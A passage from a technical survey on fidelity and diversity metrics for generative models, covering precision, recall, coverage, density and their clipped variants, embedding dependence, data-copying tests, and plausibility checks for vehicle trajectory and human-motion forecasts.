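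Naeem and colleagues also checked images produced by StyleGAN. They classed the most isolated images as outliers, one for every ten other images. The outliers had more distortions and unusual content. Adding them to the rest raised recall by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%. Naeem and colleagues selected the outliers for their isolation, so these images were bound to have unusually large balls. But StyleGAN produced them without anyone trying to raise its recall.

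Another set of experiments tested whether the scores detect missing modes. A mode is a distinct kind of output, such as one digit in a set of handwritten digits. The real distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians, and the generated one began as an exact match. When Naeem and colleagues removed one mode at a time, recall and coverage both fell gradually. When they instead shifted samples from nine modes at once to the tenth, coverage still fell gradually, but recall did not fall until about 90% of the samples came from the tenth.

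Recall fails here because a rare mode still belongs to the support, which is also why the highest values on the original curve missed the shortage of dogs. At 90% concentration, each of the nine shrunken modes has about 1.1% of the generated samples, compared with 10% of the real ones, but those few generated samples have larger balls and can still cover most of the mode. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) brings most of the later methods into one framework that recovers whole curves, which can contain the information that recall misses.

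Coverage reacts earlier, but only weakly at first. By the ranking argument, with k = 5 and ten well-separated modes, coverage should be about 0.88 when 55% of the generated samples come from one mode, and about 0.47 when 90% do.

### Where coverage falls short

Coverage resists inflation by absurd samples, but it doesn't penalise them. If a developer adds 10,000 strings of gibberish to 10,000 good outputs, and none of the gibberish falls inside a ball around a real sample, coverage does not change. If a perfect generator instead starts to produce gibberish for half of its 10,000 outputs, expected coverage falls only from 0.97 to 0.87, given k = 5 and 10,000 real samples. Precision and density would both fall by half. An evaluator therefore has to report coverage together with a measure of fidelity.

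Like the Vendi score, coverage tends to rise with the number of generated samples, so a fair comparison needs equal sample sizes, the same real data and the same k.

Coverage can also barely change when whole modes disappear. Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, removed digits one at a time from a set of handwritten digits that stood in for a generator's output. Recall fell as digits were removed, but coverage stayed almost constant until more than two thirds were gone. This seems to conflict with a test by Naeem and colleagues on the same dataset, in which coverage fell gradually and recall responded late. However, Naeem and colleagues describe increasing the share of zeros, which is closer to reducing the shares of the other digits than to removing them one by one. The two groups may also have used different embeddings and values of k.

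Coverage probably reacted late because it needs only one generated sample in each real ball. If some 4s look like 9s, a few generated 9s can cover many real 4s. Cheema and Urner's own version of recall requires more than one. It counts a real sample as covered only if at least k generated samples fall in the ball that reaches its 3kth nearest real neighbour. This score fell by about a tenth with each missing digit. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) shows that coverage is a special case of Cheema and Urner's recall that requires only one generated sample. The coverage score in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) also counts the generated samples in each ball, up to a cap.

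In another of Cheema and Urner's tests, coverage was the most accurate of the four scores. They compared a sphere of real points with a doughnut of generated points. The two shapes did not overlap, so all four scores should have been 0. Coverage was 0.06, density 0.20, precision 0.45 and recall 0.80. The cluster-based curve also wrongly indicated a close match. This suggests that recall's better result on the missing digits is not enough reason to replace coverage with recall.

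Scores that use real data still need a good embedding. Naeem and colleagues evaluated a generator of spoken digits by converting the sounds into images. With an embedding trained on ordinary photographs, recall was 0.029 and coverage 0.020, which suggests that the generator had almost no variety. With an untrained network with random weights, recall was 0.572 and coverage 0.653. Naeem and colleagues consider the higher values more sensible because the sounds included many different digits.

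### Why density is a weak partner for coverage

Coverage needs a fidelity score beside it, but density has problems in that role. It is not capped at 1. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that it can reach N/k, so with 10,000 real samples and k = 5 it could be as high as 2,000. A generator can get a high density by repeating outputs from the most crowded part of the real data.

Cheema and Urner saw density values of about 125 when they trained a variational autoencoder, a type of generator known for blurry images, on handwritten digits. Density then declined unevenly as the images improved. Blurry images may lie near the middle of the real data and so fall inside many balls, although Cheema and Urner did not test this explanation. Precision stayed at 1 throughout, so it did not track the improvement either.

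Density also becomes less informative in very large samples. Fox and colleagues argue that it tends towards 1 as the sample grows, if k grows suitably with it. The balls around real points contain too many generated samples in some regions and too few in others, but these errors cancel out when averaged over the real data. Their argument applies when real data can occur wherever the generator produces samples, so gibberish completely outside the real support would still lower density. Density can still be useful for comparing generators at the same sample size.

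Precision has a clear upper limit and its scores are easy to explain, but an evaluator who prefers it to density should check separately for generated samples that cluster around real outliers, because those samples count fully toward precision.

### Copying the real data

A generator can get excellent scores on all these measures by copying the real data. Every copied sample lies in the ball of its original, so precision, recall and coverage are all 1. Density is 1, or 1.2 with k = 5 if points on the edge of a ball count as inside. Copying therefore scores better than drawing new samples from the true distribution, which has an expected coverage of 0.969 with k = 5. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues note that such a generator also gets a perfect FID, although it produces nothing new.

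An evaluator can remove this bonus by using real data held out from training. But copying would still score well, because the training data and the held-out data come from the same distribution. A generator that returned random training samples would score about as well as a perfect one, and small changes to each copy would make little difference. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) describes common tests that give high scores to generators that produce slight variations of their training set.

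Detecting copies requires a separate measure. *M3-Score* finds the distance from each real image to its nearest real neighbour and takes the median. It treats any generated image that is closer than this to a real image as a probable near-duplicate. This threshold seems to flag too many images. If a perfect generator produced entirely new images, about half of them would fall below the median, just as half of real images do. A copying rate of 50% is therefore not good evidence of copying.

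*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* avoids this problem by checking whether generated samples are closer to the training data than held-out samples are. If they are, coming from the same distribution as the training data cannot explain the closeness.

Copying can be harder to find when a generator combines pieces of several training images. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports the share of generated images that match a training image, and finds exact copies among the outputs of generators trained on small photographs. It acknowledges that its approach might miss a generator that makes such collages. A collage could fall inside the real support without closely matching any single training image, so it would count towards both precision and coverage.

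## How reliable are the fidelity and diversity metrics now in use?

Papers that propose a new metric usually test it only on the few failures it was designed to fix. Räisä and colleagues collected these tests from the literature, added some of their own and applied them all to six pairs of metrics. Every metric failed many tests, and the researchers concluded that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. Two of Räisä's co-authors, van Breugel and van der Schaar, had helped to develop one of the six pairs.

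### What the tests require

Räisä and colleagues list six properties that a good metric should have:

- *Purpose.* It measures something useful in itself, gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or stands in for a quantity that is impractical to measure.
- *Hyperparameters.* It has few settings, and their effects are clear.
- *Data.* It works with the amount of real data available, which they set at 1,000 samples.
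- *Bounds.* It has a clear minimum and maximum.
- *Invariance.* It ignores changes that don't affect quality, such as a change of units.
- *Computation.* It runs in a reasonable time.

They tested the first five in 15 artificial settings where they knew how a good metric should behave, and a program applied fixed pass criteria. In one setting, for example, the generated distribution moves past an identical real one. To pass the purpose criterion, the score must be at least 0.2 higher when the two coincide than when they are far apart. To pass the bounds criterion, it must also be within 0.05 of 1 when they coincide and within 0.05 of 0 at the extremes. Many settings have versions with different numbers of dimensions, often 1, 8 and 64, and a metric has to pass in all of them.

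This gives 30 results for each metric. Density passes 18, the most of any fidelity metric. The best diversity metrics are coverage and recall cover (proposed by Cheema and Urner), which pass 13 each, while recall passes 9. These totals are only a rough guide, because some settings count several times and not every test matters to every user.

The table shows how the six diversity metrics did on seven of the purpose checks. Integrated β-recall uses a neural network trained to fit the real data into a single sphere. Symmetric recall and probabilistic recall are explained below.

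| Check | Recall | Coverage | Integrated β-recall | Recall cover | Symmetric recall | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Generated data too narrow or too wide | High | Fail | Low | Fail | Fail | High |
| One wide component covers two real modes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Modes removed one at a time | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
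| Nine of ten modes shrink together | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Modes missing, then invented | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| One sphere inside another | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Recall fails the outlier check and coverage passes it, which matches the results of Naeem and colleagues. It is more surprising that recall cover fails when modes disappear one at a time, since its score fell steadily in Cheema and Urner's own test with missing digits. But that test used one dataset, and here a failure in any one of three dimensions is enough to fail the check.

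### Should a generator that is too wide score high or low?

In the table, "high" and "low" both count as passes. Suppose almost all real values lie between −2 and 2, and a generator produces values with the same average but 1,000 times the spread. The generator can produce every realistic value, but fewer than 2 in 1,000 of its samples fall between −2 and 2.

The generator's diversity can be considered high because it covers everything in the real data, or low because realistic samples are so rare. Räisä and colleagues call these the high and low readings, and they accept either as long as a metric uses the same one in every version of the check.

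Both readings are defensible. The high reading suits someone who can generate a million samples and easily discard the bad ones, because they will still find the whole range of good ones. Someone who asks for five plans and has to choose among them will probably get five useless ones, so the low reading suits them better. The choice also affects gaming, because a developer who spreads outputs too widely keeps full credit for diversity under the high reading but loses it under the low one.

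All six diversity metrics fail a related purpose check for mode collapse. The real data has two equal modes that gradually move apart, and the generated data has one wide component covering both. At the largest separation, the modes are five standard deviations apart in each dimension, and the generated component is nearly twice as wide as the real data overall. A metric passes if it stays within a range of 0.05 (high) or falls by at least 0.2 (low).

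By the ranking argument from the previous section, coverage with k = 5 should fall from about 0.97 to about 0.86, at least in one dimension. That drop is too large for the high reading and too small for the low one. A metric that fails this check therefore gives a score that is hard to interpret, though it doesn't necessarily give the collapsed generator a perfect score.

The two readings can also diverge on real generators. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluated the image generator LDM-256 with and without labels specifying what kind of object to draw.

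| Score | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Recall | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Vendi score | 126.94 | 30.83 |

Removing the labels more than tripled recall, which on its own would suggest much greater diversity, but coverage and the Vendi score both fell sharply. The most likely explanation is that the images generated without labels were more scattered and less realistic, which gave them larger balls, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

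### Why high dimensions favour one direction

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, where distances behave in unfamiliar ways. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) shows the effect with two spheres that share a centre. The real samples lie on the surface of one, which has radius 1, and the generated samples lie on the surface of the other. The surfaces coincide only when the radii are equal, so precision and recall should be high then and low otherwise. This holds in two dimensions, but in high dimensions the scores also depend heavily on whether the generated sphere is inside or outside the real one.

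With 1,000 real samples on a unit sphere in 128 dimensions and k = 5, two random real samples are usually about 1.41 apart, and a sample's fifth nearest neighbour is about 1.24 away. The ball around each real sample therefore has a radius of about 1.24 and contains the centre of the sphere, which is only 1 away. A generated sample 0.5 from the centre is typically about 1.12 from a real sample, so it lies inside most of the balls. If it is 1.5 from the centre, even the nearest real sample is about 1.55 away, so it lies outside all of them.

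The next table shows the approximate results. Complementary precision is the share of generated samples whose own ball contains at least one real sample.

| Score | Generated radius 0.5 | Generated radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 |
| Complementary precision | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0 |

All eight values should be 0. Recall is too high when a generator's outputs spread too far. Coverage is too high when they don't spread far enough, so it can miss a loss of variety when all the outputs move towards the middle.

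The same geometry explains some unusually high density values. Räisä and colleagues found that density is usually close to 1 for good data but reached about 200 in high-dimensional versions of two checks. That is the maximum possible with 1,000 real samples and k = 5. It means that nearly every generated sample is inside the ball around nearly every real sample, as happens when the generated samples are all near the centre. Density was about 1 when the real and generated distributions were identical, so the higher values did not indicate better data.

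Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved a version of the asymmetry for spheres. As the number of dimensions grows, precision tends to 1 if the generated distribution fills the inside of the real sphere and to 0 if it lies outside, provided that the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially. The proof for the inside case requires only one real sample whose nearest neighbour is at least √2 times the radius away. The ball around that sample contains more than half of the interior, and the share it misses becomes negligible as dimensions are added. Enough samples would shrink the balls and remove the effect, but the number required is impractical.

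They suspect that the same thing happens with other closed shapes, though they haven't proved it, and they give no bounds for a fixed number of dimensions. Their evidence from photographs suggests that the effect isn't limited to spheres. They changed the contrast of real images from two datasets and compared them with unaltered ones. Washed-out images, with 40% of normal contrast, always had higher precision than images with normal or increased contrast. Over-exposed images, with double the normal contrast, always had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although neither distortion adds meaningful variety.

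To fix this, they define symmetric precision as the lower of precision and complementary precision, and symmetric recall as the lower of recall and coverage. In the example with spheres, both are correctly 0 on either side. Räisä and colleagues confirmed that both metrics pass the sphere check, but both fail several other basic checks.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed expected symmetric precision, the lower of precision and complementary precision, to resist outliers as well, but it fails the outlier check. A likely reason is that the real outlier sits where the generated distribution ends up. In 64 dimensions, a point at the centre of the generated data lies inside most of the balls around generated points, so the outlier can raise both scores.

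### Requiring more samples, or giving partial credit

Other repairs change the condition for counting a sample. Precision cover, the fidelity counterpart of Cheema and Urner's recall cover, also requires several samples in a ball, which is meant to keep regions where data is extremely rare from affecting the score. It is the only one of the six fidelity metrics that passes the outlier check on both purpose and bounds. But it fails both checks in which a generator loses modes without producing anything unrealistic. Its score should stay constant in those checks, so it seems to measure diversity as well as fidelity.

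Probabilistic precision and recall, which Park and Kim proposed in 2023, give all the balls in a dataset the same radius R, set to 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth nearest neighbour, so an outlier no longer gets a huge ball. A sample at distance r from the centre of a ball has a probability of 1 − r/R of belonging to the support, or 0 if it is outside the ball. The metric combines the probabilities from all the balls as if they were independent. For example, a sample halfway to the edge of one ball and three quarters of the way to the edge of another has a combined probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.

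Probabilistic precision and recall pass the most purpose checks of the original six pairs, with nine of 14 for fidelity and seven of 14 for diversity. However, each metric passes only two of 13 checks on bounds, partly because a perfect generator does not reliably score 1. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), both metrics are about 0.925 for two samples from the same 32-dimensional Gaussian. The pair may therefore be better for comparing generators than for deciding whether one is good enough.

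### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

The same paper proposes two metrics whose absolute values are meant to be interpretable. A score of 0.7 should mean that a dataset does as well as one with 70% good samples and 30% bad ones.

Clipped Density changes ordinary density in two places:

1. It limits the radius of each real ball to the median radius, so real outliers no longer have huge balls.
2. It limits the credit for each generated sample to 1, so a sample that lies in many balls can't make up for a bad one.

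Suppose k = 2 and there are three generated samples. Two of them each lie in three real balls, and the third lies in none. Ordinary density is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0) / 3 = 1, which looks perfect. Limiting each sample's credit to 1 lowers the score to 2/3. The final step divides this score by the one the real data gets when each real sample is compared with the others, and limits the result to 1.

RESFLOW, a generator of small photographs, shows why the radius matters. Its density of 2.47 was the highest of 13 generators, while PFGM++, one of the best by Clipped Density, had 0.65. Four unusual real images, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have two legs, each had more than 10,000 of RESFLOW's 50,000 images in its ball. More than 48,000 real images had none. RESFLOW's density was high because its images fell near real outliers, and apparently nobody had intended this. With clipping,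 RESFLOW scored 0.00 and PFGM++ scored 0.39.

Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in the ball around each real sample, gives full credit for k or more, and averages the results. It doesn't limit the radius, because each ball is supposed to represent the same share of the real data. With k = 5 and large samples of equal size, the raw score is about 0.75 for a perfect generator and 0.47 if half of the outputs are nonsense. A correction based on the expected raw score converts these values to 1 and 0.5. Clipped Coverage penalises nonsense far more than ordinary coverage does.

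The main tests used photographs in ten classes. They added noise images to the generated set, added them to both the real and generated sets at the same rate, or replaced nine classes with the tenth. Another test moved one Gaussian past another, with an outlier on each side. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage were the only metrics that behaved as intended in every test for their type. These tests are fair, but the paper's own definition of good behaviour favours the new metrics, particularly the requirement that scores fall steadily as bad samples are added.

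Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage also did reasonably well on the independent suite by Räisä and colleagues. Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 checks. Clipped Coverage passed the purpose check for mode collapse, on the low reading, which none of the six older diversity metrics had passed. Both still failed the sphere check and failed to detect a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones.

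The absolute values of these metrics are harder to interpret reliably. The correction for Clipped Coverage assumes that good samples follow the real distribution exactly and that bad ones fall outside every ball around a real sample, but generators also make outputs that are slightly wrong. The best score for the small photographs was about 0.4, which *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* describes as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. A person would not necessarily reject 60% of the images.

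A Clipped Density of 1 is also ambiguous. One ImageNet generator, DiT-XL-2 with guidance, scored 1.00 only because the final score is capped at 1. Its uncapped score was well above the real data's, so its images were more concentrated in crowded regions than real images are. The paper acknowledges that its tests aren't exhaustive, that the metrics don't detect memorisation, and that the choice of embedding is still open.

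### How much depends on the embedding

Dombrowski and colleagues examined the embedding with a metric of their own, the Image Retrieval Score. For each generated image, a program finds the nearest real image in the training set. The score is the share of the training set that at least one generated image retrieves:

Image Retrieval Score = (number of different real images retrieved) / (number of real images).

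If each of n generated images retrieved one of N real images at random, the expected score would be 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. With twice as many generated images as real ones, this is about 86.5%. Dombrowski and colleagues tested how close nine embeddings came to this ideal by using real photographs in place of generated ones.

None of them reached it. The photographs were equally varied in every case, but with straight-line distance the scores ranged from 40.8% for an embedding called data2vec to 71.3% for a network with random weights. With cosine distance, data2vec moved from last place to first, at 73.1%.

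A higher score doesn't mean an embedding is better, either. The random network tended to match images by overall composition, pairing a dog with a child of similar outline, for example. At least five of the nine embeddings gave the same match for about 3% of ImageNet images, while no two gave the same match for almost 40%. When at least five gave the same match, the random network also gave it only 12% of the time, compared with 89% for the SwAV embedding.

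To compensate, Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the score a generator would reach with unlimited samples, then divide it by the same estimate for held-out real images. In a test with real photographs, the adjusted score closely followed the number of ImageNet classes included and reached 1 when all were present, while recall levelled off at about 0.8. The result is useful, but a score near 1 was likely because the test images were real and the method divides by the score for real images. The adjusted score also separated generators that coverage could not. Across six sizes of one ImageNet model, the adjusted score ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, while coverage was between 0.95 and 0.97.

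The Image Retrieval Score does not test whether outputs are plausible. Even an absurd output has a nearest real image, so sufficiently varied nonsense could retrieve many different real images. The method assumes that generated images are composed of real ones, and its ideal generator has memorised the whole training set. The adjusted score can also exceed 1. One face generator that used the features of training images as input scored 1.51.

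Metrics for text depend on embeddings too. In 2024, Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted precision and recall from images to text and used them to compare language models such as Llama-2 and Mistral. They reported a trade-off between quality and diversity, particularly in models tuned on instructions or human feedback. Those models are now old, but the approach made it possible to measure both properties without a matching reference answer for each output. However, a fluent answer with a false claim could easily have an embedding close to those of true answers and count towards both scores.

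### Are the tests too harsh?

Räisä and colleagues address the objection that artificial data is too simple to show how metrics behave in practice. They reply that simple data lets them isolate one problem at a time and know the correct answer, and that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The contrast experiment and RESFLOW's density score support them, since in both cases a failure first described with artificial data also appeared with photographs.

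Another objection is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They accept this but argue that the metrics fail too many checks for it to change the conclusion. Some of the criteria are debatable. In one check, two 64-dimensional cubes share 20% of their volume, and the metrics are supposed to score 0.2. But the cubes are offset by only 0.025 in each dimension, or about 0.2 in total, while two random points in one cube are typically more than 3 apart. For many purposes, it would be reasonable to treat the cubes as nearly identical.

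*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* objects more strongly to the check with invented modes. When a generator puts half of its samples into five modes that don't exist, the real modes get half as many samples as before. A metric that follows the low reading should therefore fall, but the check counts a fall as a failure. This is inconsistent with the checks that accept either reading. The paper also objects that Clipped Coverage failed one check by scoring 0.947 when the minimum was 0.95. It reports that rerunning the original code changed seven results for the older metrics because the program chose different random numbers each time, so a pass or fail near a threshold can be a matter of chance.

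Even so, removing the doubtful checks would not make most of the metrics reliable. All twelve original metrics fail the same four purpose checks. Without those four checks, coverage and recall would pass only five of the remaining ten. Probabilistic precision would pass nine, which is a good result for comparing generators, but it would still fail most of the checks on bounds.

The last objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful, and that reviewers might reject promising new metrics for failing a few checks. Räisä and colleagues agree that a metric doesn't have to pass every check, but they want users to know which failures could affect the users' own data. They advise checking whether several suitable metrics lead to the same conclusion. They recommend avoiding precision, recall and symmetric precision for data with outliers, and they don't recommend any of the tested metrics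 for deciding whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

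## What happens when every output must pass a physical test of plausibility?

Precision and density estimate plausibility from distances in an embedding, but in some fields a program can check it directly. It can test a forecast of a vehicle's path against a map, because a car can't drive through a building, and a forecast of a person's movements against a skeleton, because a thigh bone doesn't get longer during a walk. Researchers in these fields have their models generate several forecasts at once, because the same past can lead to different futures.

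### Judging only the best forecast

*Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) provides more than 320,000 five-second recordings of traffic in Pittsburgh and Miami. A model receives the first two seconds of a vehicle's path and forecasts the next three. It can submit k forecasts, but each recording has only one real future to compare them with.

The final displacement error (FDE) of a forecast is the distance between its end point and the vehicle's real position at that time. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps. minFDE and minADE are the lowest FDE and ADE among the k forecasts. Chang and colleagues instead calculate minADE as the ADE of the forecast with the lowest FDE, so values from different papers aren't always comparable.

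Taking the lowest error is reasonable because a model shouldn't lose points for forecasting both a left turn and a straight path when the driver could have taken either. But the other forecasts then don't affect the score, however bad they are. As Chang and colleagues point out, a model with five good forecasts gets the same error as a model with one good forecast and four bad ones. Making more forecasts also lowers the error, even if the method is no better. A simple method that copies the futures of similar past paths had a minFDE of 7.88 metres with one forecast and 3.29 metres with six.

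Comparing forecasts with more than one real future solves only part of this problem. In *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020) used a dataset called Forking Paths, in which several people each chose a path for the same simulated pedestrian. They measured the error of the closest forecast to each path and averaged these errors, so a model that misses one path gets a worse score. They consider this sufficient to evaluate both diversity and plausibility, but if five of a model's 20 forecasts closely match all the real paths, the other 15 can go anywhere without affecting the score.

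### A ratio that rewards bad forecasts

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse and Admissible Trajectory Forecasting through Multimodal Context Understanding*, proposed a diversity score that needs only one real future:

rF = avgFDE / minFDE,

where avgFDE is the mean final error of the k forecasts. A high value is supposed to mean that the forecasts spread out while at least one of them is accurate.

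Suppose six forecasts have final errors of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 metres. The average is 2.5 and the minimum (minFDE) is 1, so rF, the ratio of the two, is 2.5. If the last five forecasts instead all end at the same point in a river, 50 metres from the car's real position, minFDE is still 1, but rF rises to 251/6, or about 41.8.

rF also rises when the best forecast becomes more accurate. If the smallest error in the original set falls from 1 metre to 0.5, rF nearly doubles to 4.8, although the forecasts are about as spread out as before. A difference in rF between two models could therefore come from spread, accuracy or both.

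### Checking forecasts against a map

Park and colleagues knew that rF ignores the road, so they reported it with two scores that use a map of the drivable area. Chang and colleagues had already introduced one of these, Drivable Area Compliance, which some later papers call Drivable Area Count. If m of the k forecasts leave the drivable area at any point,

Drivable Area Compliance = (k − m) / k.

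The other score, Drivable Area Occupancy, was new:

Drivable Area Occupancy = (drivable pixels that the forecasts cover) / (all drivable pixels).

Both counts come from a grid of 224 by 224 pixels around the vehicle, and Park and colleagues multiply the result by 10,000 to make it readable. The table shows their results for four models on Argoverse, with 12 forecasts per vehicle. The last model is their own.

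| Model | minFDE | rF | Compliance | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIRE | 1.453 | 3.188 | 0.457 | 15.17 |
| R2P2-MA | 1.771 | 3.054 | 0.955 | 37.18 |
| MATF-GAN | 2.313 | 1.175 | 0.960 | 11.47 |
| AttGlobal-CAM-NF | 1.124 | 3.282 | 0.968 | 28.64 |

DESIRE ranks second on both minFDE and rF, but more than half of its forecasts leave the drivable area. Anyone comparing it with R2P2-MA on accuracy and rF alone would choose DESIRE, even though R2P2-MA keeps more than 95% of its forecasts within that area.

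Compliance has the opposite weakness, since twelve copies of one safe path would get a perfect score. MATF-GAN scores 0.960 on compliance, but its rF of 1.175 suggests that its forecasts hardly differ.

Occupancy is low for both DESIRE and MATF-GAN, probably for different reasons. DESIRE loses credit when its forecasts leave the road, and MATF-GAN covers few pixels because its forecasts lie close together. Occupancy therefore combines spread and admissibility better than the other scores. But Park and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish forecasts that follow several sensible routes from ones that scatter randomly across the road, so they recommend using all three scores together.

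### How strict should the road test be?

Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, object that Occupancy favours longer paths. If a model forecasts the same directions at twice the speed, its paths are twice as long and cover about twice as many pixels. A developer could therefore raise Occupancy by making every forecast too fast, if the road is long enough.

They also object that the drivable area is too loose a test. Chang and colleagues define it as the area where a vehicle can physically drive, even if driving there is illegal. It includes the shoulder and oncoming lanes, so a forecast in which a car drives down the wrong side of the road gets full credit.

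Chen and colleagues replace Compliance with the Admissibility Triad Test (ATT), which accepts a forecast only if it meets three conditions:

1. Every point of the path lies in the drivable area.
2. At the end of the path, the car's direction is within 90 degrees of the direction of a lane it is in.
3. Its acceleration along the path is between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared, a range meant to represent normal driving.

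All five models compared on Argoverse had Compliance between 0.990 and 0.992, so the scores barely distinguished them. ATT ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 and reversed the order of two models. HiVT had the highest Compliance and the lowest ATT, while TNT had the highest ATT.

The reversal depends on the extra weight that Chen and colleagues give difficult scenes in the overall ATT. Their results for twelve types of scene make it possible to remove that weighting. If every scene counts equally, HiVT scores about 0.92 and TNT about 0.91. ATT is still clearly stricter than Compliance, but TNT's advantage comes from difficult scenes, such as difficult turns with long paths, where TNT scored 0.80 and HiVT 0.71.

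They also report how many forecasts pass each condition. Lane direction has the lowest pass rate for every model, from 0.54 to 0.82. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. A forecast has to pass all three conditions, so the combined pass rate can't be higher than the lowest individual one, but HiVT's pass rate for lane direction is 0.55 and its lowest ATT for any type of scene is 0.71. The pass rates may come from a different selection of forecasts, so they are weak evidence about which condition matters most.

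A stricter test also rejects more good forecasts. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child decelerates at much more than 2 metres per second squared, so ATT would reject a correct forecast of an emergency stop. It could also reject a forecast that ends while a car is in the oncoming lane passing a cyclist. Both manoeuvres are rare, but a self-driving car needs to anticipate them.

Chen and colleagues measure variety in direction and speed separately to avoid favouring long paths. Their direction score is the average angle between pairs of forecasts, with each forecast represented by a straight line from start to end. Doubling the length of every path doesn't change this score. But the score doesn't test whether forecasts are admissible, so a forecast that turns into a field can raise it. The speed score does include a test, because they shorten any path that breaks the acceleration limit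 before comparing it with the others.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the road

Developers can also use a physical test during training. In *Diverse Probabilistic Trajectory Forecasting with Admissibility Constraints*, Calem, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2023) started with a model that produced nearly identical forecasts. They trained an additional network to choose 12 forecasts together, using a diversity reward related to the determinant. They then penalized each forecast position outside the drivable area, with larger penalties for positions farther from the road.

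The table shows their results on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The version trained only with the road penalty used a simpler network.

| Training | minFDE | Forecasts leaving the road | rF | Spread of end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.682 | 2.5% | 1.246 | 0.165 |
| Road penalty only | 2.723 | 2.3% | 1.046 | 0.058 |
| Diversity reward only | 1.594 | 8.3% | 4.948 | 3.033 |
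| Both | 1.449 | 2.8% | 4.907 | 2.842 |

Adding the penalty to the diversity reward cut the share of off-road forecasts by about two thirds but the spread of end points by only 6%. Most of the extra variety therefore didn't depend on leaving the road. The best forecast also became more accurate, perhaps because forecasts that had been off the road now covered real possibilities.

rF barely changed, so it would not have revealed the improvement. With only the road penalty, the forecasts became even more alike than in the original model, since the safest way to avoid the penalty was to stay close to one good path.

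The penalty and the Compliance score both use the drivable area, so the model scored well on what it was trained to do. The 2.8% figure doesn't show how many forecasts went into oncoming traffic, and the penalty didn't discourage them.

Ma and colleagues used a softer test. They rewarded forecasts for being likely under a traffic model they had already trained, and for keeping the two closest end points apart. When they removed the reward for likelihood, the separation score for five forecasts rose from 8.15 to 24.83, but the forecasts became much less accurate, with minFDE rising from 4.62 to 19.40.

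Keeping the likelihood reward did not prevent every kind of gaming. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the mean distance between end points instead of the smallest one, all but one of the forecasts became the same path, the remaining one went far away, and minFDE more than doubled to 11.43. The reason may be how many pairs a distant forecast affects. In a set of five, one distant forecast makes four of the ten pairs far apart. Two distant forecasts at the same point make six pairs far apart, but the model then loses likelihood on two forecasts instead of one. A single absurd forecast therefore raises the mean the most for the likelihood lost.

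### Limbs that change length

Human movement is a stricter physical test than driving because a person's bones stay the same length. *Nonisotropic Gaussian Diffusion for Realistic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (Curreli, Muhle and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take half a second of movement as input and forecast the next two seconds. The usual diversity score in this field is APD, which is calculated from joint positions.

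They measure two faults in each forecast. If a limb's true length is b and its length in frame t of the forecast is b(t), then

limb stretching in frame t = |b − b(t)| / b

limb jitter in frame t = |b(t + 1) − b(t)| / b.

A forearm that is 10% too long throughout the forecast has a lot of stretching but no jitter. One that alternates between slightly too long and slightly too short has both. The next table shows the averages on AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. The stretching and jitter values appear to be percentages. The final column shows APDE, which compares the spread of a model's forecasts with that of real futures.

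| Model | APD | Mean stretching | Mean jitter | APDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivSamp | 24.724 | 11.17 | 0.82 | 15.837 |
| DLow | 13.170 | 8.41 | 0.40 | 4.243 |
| GSPS | 12.465 | 6.65 | 0.29 | 4.678 |
| CoMusion | 10.848 | 4.04 | 0.25 | 2.328 |
| SkeletonDiffusion | 9.456 | 3.15 | 0.20 | 2.067 |
| BeLFusion | 9.376 | 7.19 | 0.34 | 1.977 |
| TPK | 9.283 | 7.34 | 0.34 | 2.265 |
| Repeating the last pose | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.292 |

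DivSamp has by far the highest APD and the worst stretching and jitter. SkeletonDiffusion, Curreli and colleagues' model, has less than 40% of DivSamp's APD but the most realistic limbs of any trained model. Repeating the last pose gets a perfect limb score while forecasting no movement, so the limb test, like Compliance for cars, is not sufficient on its own.

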